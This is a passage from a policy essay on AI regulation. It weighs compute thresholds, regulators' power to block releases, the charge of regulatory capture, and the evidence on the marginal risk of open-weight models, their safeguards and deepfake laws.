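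Anthropic has also proposed narrower versions of the blocking power. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency might act only on specified failures, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to go to court first. A draft bill that the company showed members of Congress set a higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The word "imminent" could exclude a model that helps someone work towards a weapon over a year or two.

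None of these proposals bans open-weight models. In July 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). In October, Guillaume Princen, the international chief, made the broader claim that open models carry more risk by definition, regardless of their capabilities. Constantin cites a test in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the requests involving offensive hacking or dual-use biology. The result is good evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show how useful the model's help would be.

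The Anthropic framework could still stop an open release indirectly. Under it, a model's risk would be judged "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed developer could point to its filters and account monitoring, but an open developer could not, so an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed. In extreme cases the agency could also order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open developer can't do. Brooks made a similar objection to SB 1047. Amodei's side can answer that open release is riskier, at least for models with dangerous capabilities. The waiting period would be a smaller burden. An open developer would probably have to hold back the weights until the period ended, since it couldn't stop people who downloaded them from using the model for AI research.

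### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to oversee. In this debate, critics mostly use the term for leading companies that promote rules their rivals can't afford. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied it to Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was preparing to go public. But Karpf didn't want less regulation. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and described the existing race between unencumbered companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes.

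Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough. According to Stanton, he told readers in November that one reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. This is a reasonable argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that the rules Anthropic prefers would be fair to its competitors.

The design of the rules matters more here than anyone's motives. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and recommended independent expertise, broad participation in rulemaking and a waiting period before former regulators take industry jobs. Anthropic has proposed a framework in which an agency could rate evaluators and assign them to companies at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Its draft bill looks weaker on this point because, as Bot Mutiny notes, the bill would let AI companies pay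 their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

### Capability and company size as triggers

Some proposals do not rely on compute alone. Heim and Koessler favoured using compute only to determine who has to test their models, and basing the heavier duties on tested capability. This avoids the circularity of a trigger based on capability alone, which would require testing a model to find out whether it had to be tested.

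The tests would cost an open developer more than a standard safety check would. Seger and colleagues wanted them to cover what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm, so the developer would have to attempt that fine-tuning itself or pay someone else to. The developer could publish the weights if the model still proved harmless, but might have to keep them private if it proved dangerous. This trigger would place the heaviest burden on the models that most worry its supporters, if the tests are good enough to identify them.

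Another option is to regulate companies by their size or spending, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Anthropic's framework combines this approach with a compute threshold. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, but the revenue and spending criteria would exempt most small open developers. The spending criterion would also cover a heavily funded laboratory that gives its models away and earns little from them.

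A large open developer such as Meta could easily afford the required reports and outside evaluations. Its main financial risk would be that an agency blocks the release of a model the company has already paid to train. A small company that distilled a dangerous model would escape the rules completely. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and says governments might then have to add a threshold based on capability.

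## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Most of these arguments date from 2023 and 2024, when both sides were largely making predictions. Some evidence now exists to check those predictions, but it is much better on compute than on the effects of the laws.

### Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. A commenter on the post noted that the wording does not rule out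 the largest Claude models exceeding 10^26 operations.

This is awkward for the three American state laws, which all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Under California's SB 53, as National Law Review summarises it, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is. The company still counts as a "frontier developer" as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

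The disclosure also weakens Senator Wiener's defence of the 10^26 threshold. He argued that the threshold identifies models nobody has examined yet, but a company can now advance the frontier while staying below it.

Better training methods explain much of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then modelled the score as

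capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. A second method, which followed the models with the best training methods instead of the highest scores, gave a central estimate of nine. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, these rates imply:

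| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× (second method) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50× (highest estimate) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

At the central rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls from the American threshold to below the European one in about 15 months. In at least one case, the fall was faster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the figure for the largest Llama 3.1, yet V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. The EU presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but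 not for V3.

The pace may have picked up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the loss figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of overall capability did not speed up as much.

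This evidence supports Brooks's view that compute thresholds are "coarse proxies", at least when legislators fix them in statute. But it supports finding a better trigger as much as having none. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can be dangerous, a law that ignores them leaves a gap, and abolishing the threshold without replacing it would widen that gap.

Lowering the threshold every year could bring startups under the rules. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost about $2 million, which many startups can afford. David Sacks has already objected that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A revenue or spending test like the one in Anthropic's framework would address much of that objection.

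Pretraining loss can miss capability gains from reinforcement learning, which limits its use as a replacement for compute thresholds. It tracks what a model has learned rather than what the training cost, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories use it to set common limits. But in Kaplan's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with evidence of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

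Those measures are closer to the danger, but a developer can't know the results before training. Under California's statute, the officials who review its definitions are to aim for early notice, simplicity and outside verification (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*), and compute does well on all three. Unfortunately, the deadline for public comments on the review was June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figure (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*).

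Regulators could settle much of this with data that developers already have. If developers reported training compute alongside the results of dangerous-capability tests, for small and distilled models as well as large ones, anyone could count how many dangerous models fall below each threshold and how many harmless ones fall above it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate, so even the best current figures are of little use for assessing the models most likely to fall below a threshold.

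### Do open weights add serious marginal risk?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the standard way to assess marginal risk. An analyst identifies a threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then estimates how much risk open models add, how hard that added risk is to defend against, and which assumptions the estimate depends on. They found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. In most areas, the evidence was too thin to show how much risk open models added, although it was clearer for sexual deepfakes.

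OpenAI ran one of the better tests since then, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level. Compared with existing open models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. This supports Brooks's claim that a developer can release a strong open model responsibly. It also shows why testing has to come before release, since OpenAI could still have kept the weights private if the result had been worse.

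Official testing has mostly measured safeguards. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Using a common method for getting around refusals, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so developers can release such models with strong refusals, though others can later remove them by fine-tuning. Like the later test of GLM-5.2, this result gives little indication of how much the model's answers would help a criminal.

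The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the drawbacks of open weights much as Brooks does. The experts also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is probably the strongest evidence for Brooks's opponents on catastrophic risk. If a closed model needs account monitoring to be safe enough, an equally capable open model will lack part of that protection. However, the companies' inability to rule out the risk doesn't establish that anyone has developed a weapon with an open model's help.

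Cybersecurity has the most evidence from real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models over the internet. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

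Both sides can cite the NCSC's findings. The NCSC found no new kinds of attack, which supports Brooks if marginal risk means only that. But attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that counts as added risk under any sensible definition, since a hospital is more likely to be breached when more attackers target it. The role of open weights is harder to isolate because the NCSC named open models and resold access together and gave no breakdown. Some attackers might have switched to resellers if the open models hadn't existed.

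The more serious incidents so far have involved frontier systems in general. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so developers will probably soon be able to publish the weights of models with similar abilities. Because of this lag, tests on a closed model today give regulators some warning of what an open model may do next year.

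The marginal risk framework has a weakness that Brooks hasn't dealt with. Every open release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so ten successive models could each add little enough risk to pass the test but together add a great deal. An assessor could correct for this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

Two kinds of evidence would narrow the disagreement. Controlled trials could compare what novices achieve with a maliciously fine-tuned open model, with a closed model and with ordinary internet access. Security agencies could record whether attackers used downloaded weights or resold access. The evidence so far favours Brooks's opponents on the volume of cyberattacks but does not settle the question of catastrophic misuse.

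### Can safeguards and rules on use do the work?

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives the most detailed results from Brooks's side. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its five FLUX.2 open-weight models and several competing models for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some to generate an image from text alone and others to alter an existing picture. Human reviewers classified the results.

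Fine-tuning before release reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the models. That left between 2 and 23 of every hundred original vulnerabilities, a more than tenfold difference. The small models that run most easily on home computers did best, which matters because people are most likely to use these without supervision.

The comparison with competitors, in which the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities, is less convincing. Cinder tested FLUX.2 repeatedly during development, and Black Forest Labs used the results to refine its safeguards. The other developers had no chance to prepare for the test in this way. The company also published rates relative to the worst model in the group, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe.

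The largest gap concerns malicious fine-tuning, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges the evaluation could not directly measure. The company only expects its safeguards to make such fine-tuning harder. It also found that moderation in deployed products could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. Its most capable open-weight models come with licences that require filters, but someone making abusive images at home can ignore the licence and leave the filters off. The two smallest FLUX.2 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters.

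Research on language models gives some reason for optimism about filtering training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused little loss of general ability, and the models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Black Forest Labs also filters its training data, so it would be useful to measure how much time, data and skill the same kind of attack needs to undo the protection in its image models.

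For sexual deepfakes, legislators have done roughly what Brooks asked for. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union has banned the tools themselves, "nudification" apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

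Neither rule depends on training compute, and a compute threshold would be nearly useless here. The documentation for the original Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 of the relevant operations per second, which puts an upper limit on the total:

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs

That is about a sixtieth of the European threshold and a six-hundredth of the American one. Frontier laws would not have covered the model, even though it and its derivatives became a common source of these images.

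Brooks's argument is strong for this kind of harm because victims and platforms can see it, it has an identifiable publisher, and removing an image helps even after the fact. The Take It Down Act depends on someone finding and reporting an image, and it does little about images that are never published. Figures on repeat uploads, prosecutions and the time platforms take to remove images would show how well the act works. The European ban has been in force for only a few days.

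Success against deepfakes would be weak evidence of success against biological weapons. A convincing test for biological weapons would check whether barriers such as DNA order screening stop people who have help from a capable model.

### Have threshold laws deterred open releases?

If thresholds deterred developers, one would expect open-weight models to cluster just below them, or companies to keep larger models closed and cite the law as the reason. There is little sign of either, although few developers publish enough information to check.

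Meta released Llama 3.1, trained with nearly four times the compute of the European threshold, a year before the EU's duties began to apply. Several of the leading Chinese open models that followed were well under the threshold. By the standard estimate, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, from April 2025, used about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from that July, used about 3.0 × 10^24. These models activate only a small part of their network for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train and run them. American export controls on chips gave Chinese companies another reason to use less compute. Both explanations are more plausible than a wish to avoid the EU's duties.

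In April 2025 Meta announced its next very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters. If Meta used the 30 trillion tokens it described for Llama 4, training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations. Meta then postponed the release, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. That July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source because of new safety concerns. Performance problems or safety concerns could explain the postponement without a compute threshold.

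Some companies have withheld open models from Europe for legal reasons other than the EU's compute threshold. Meta told Axios in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models there because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the issue was how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data, not the AI Act. The largest multimodal model in the Llama 3.2 family had 90 billion parameters, while Meta's much larger text model, which was above the threshold, remained available in Europe. The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. Britain and South Korea don't share the EU's compute threshold, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

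There is too little evidence to show whether SB 53 has had an effect. The law has been in force for eleven months, and its threshold is more than twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 and about thirty times that used to train Kimi K2. As AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, SB 53 centres on transparency and reporting, like the laws in New York and Illinois. Such duties are the least likely to stop a release.

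Developers may respond to the laws they expect as well as those they have. Stability AI warned that reporting thresholds could lead to stronger controls, and events in California lend this worry some support. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)), barely a year after the state adopted a law based mainly on disclosure. Mandatory standards are still a long way from licensing, but California is moving in the direction that open developers feared.

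American businesses are turning to Chinese open models, a shift that Brooks and Fang predicted would happen abroad. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and building up American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

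This confirms that businesses want open models and will buy from whoever supplies them, but it doesn't show that regulation created the opening for Chinese companies. The United States has never required a licence to release an open-weight model, so Chinese companies gained these customers without the restriction that Brooks and Fang warned about. American laboratories have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, because they sell access to them. To separate that motive from fear of regulation, researchers would need internal records of release decisions, or a case in which one company published a model's weights in some countries and withheld them only where a threshold applied.
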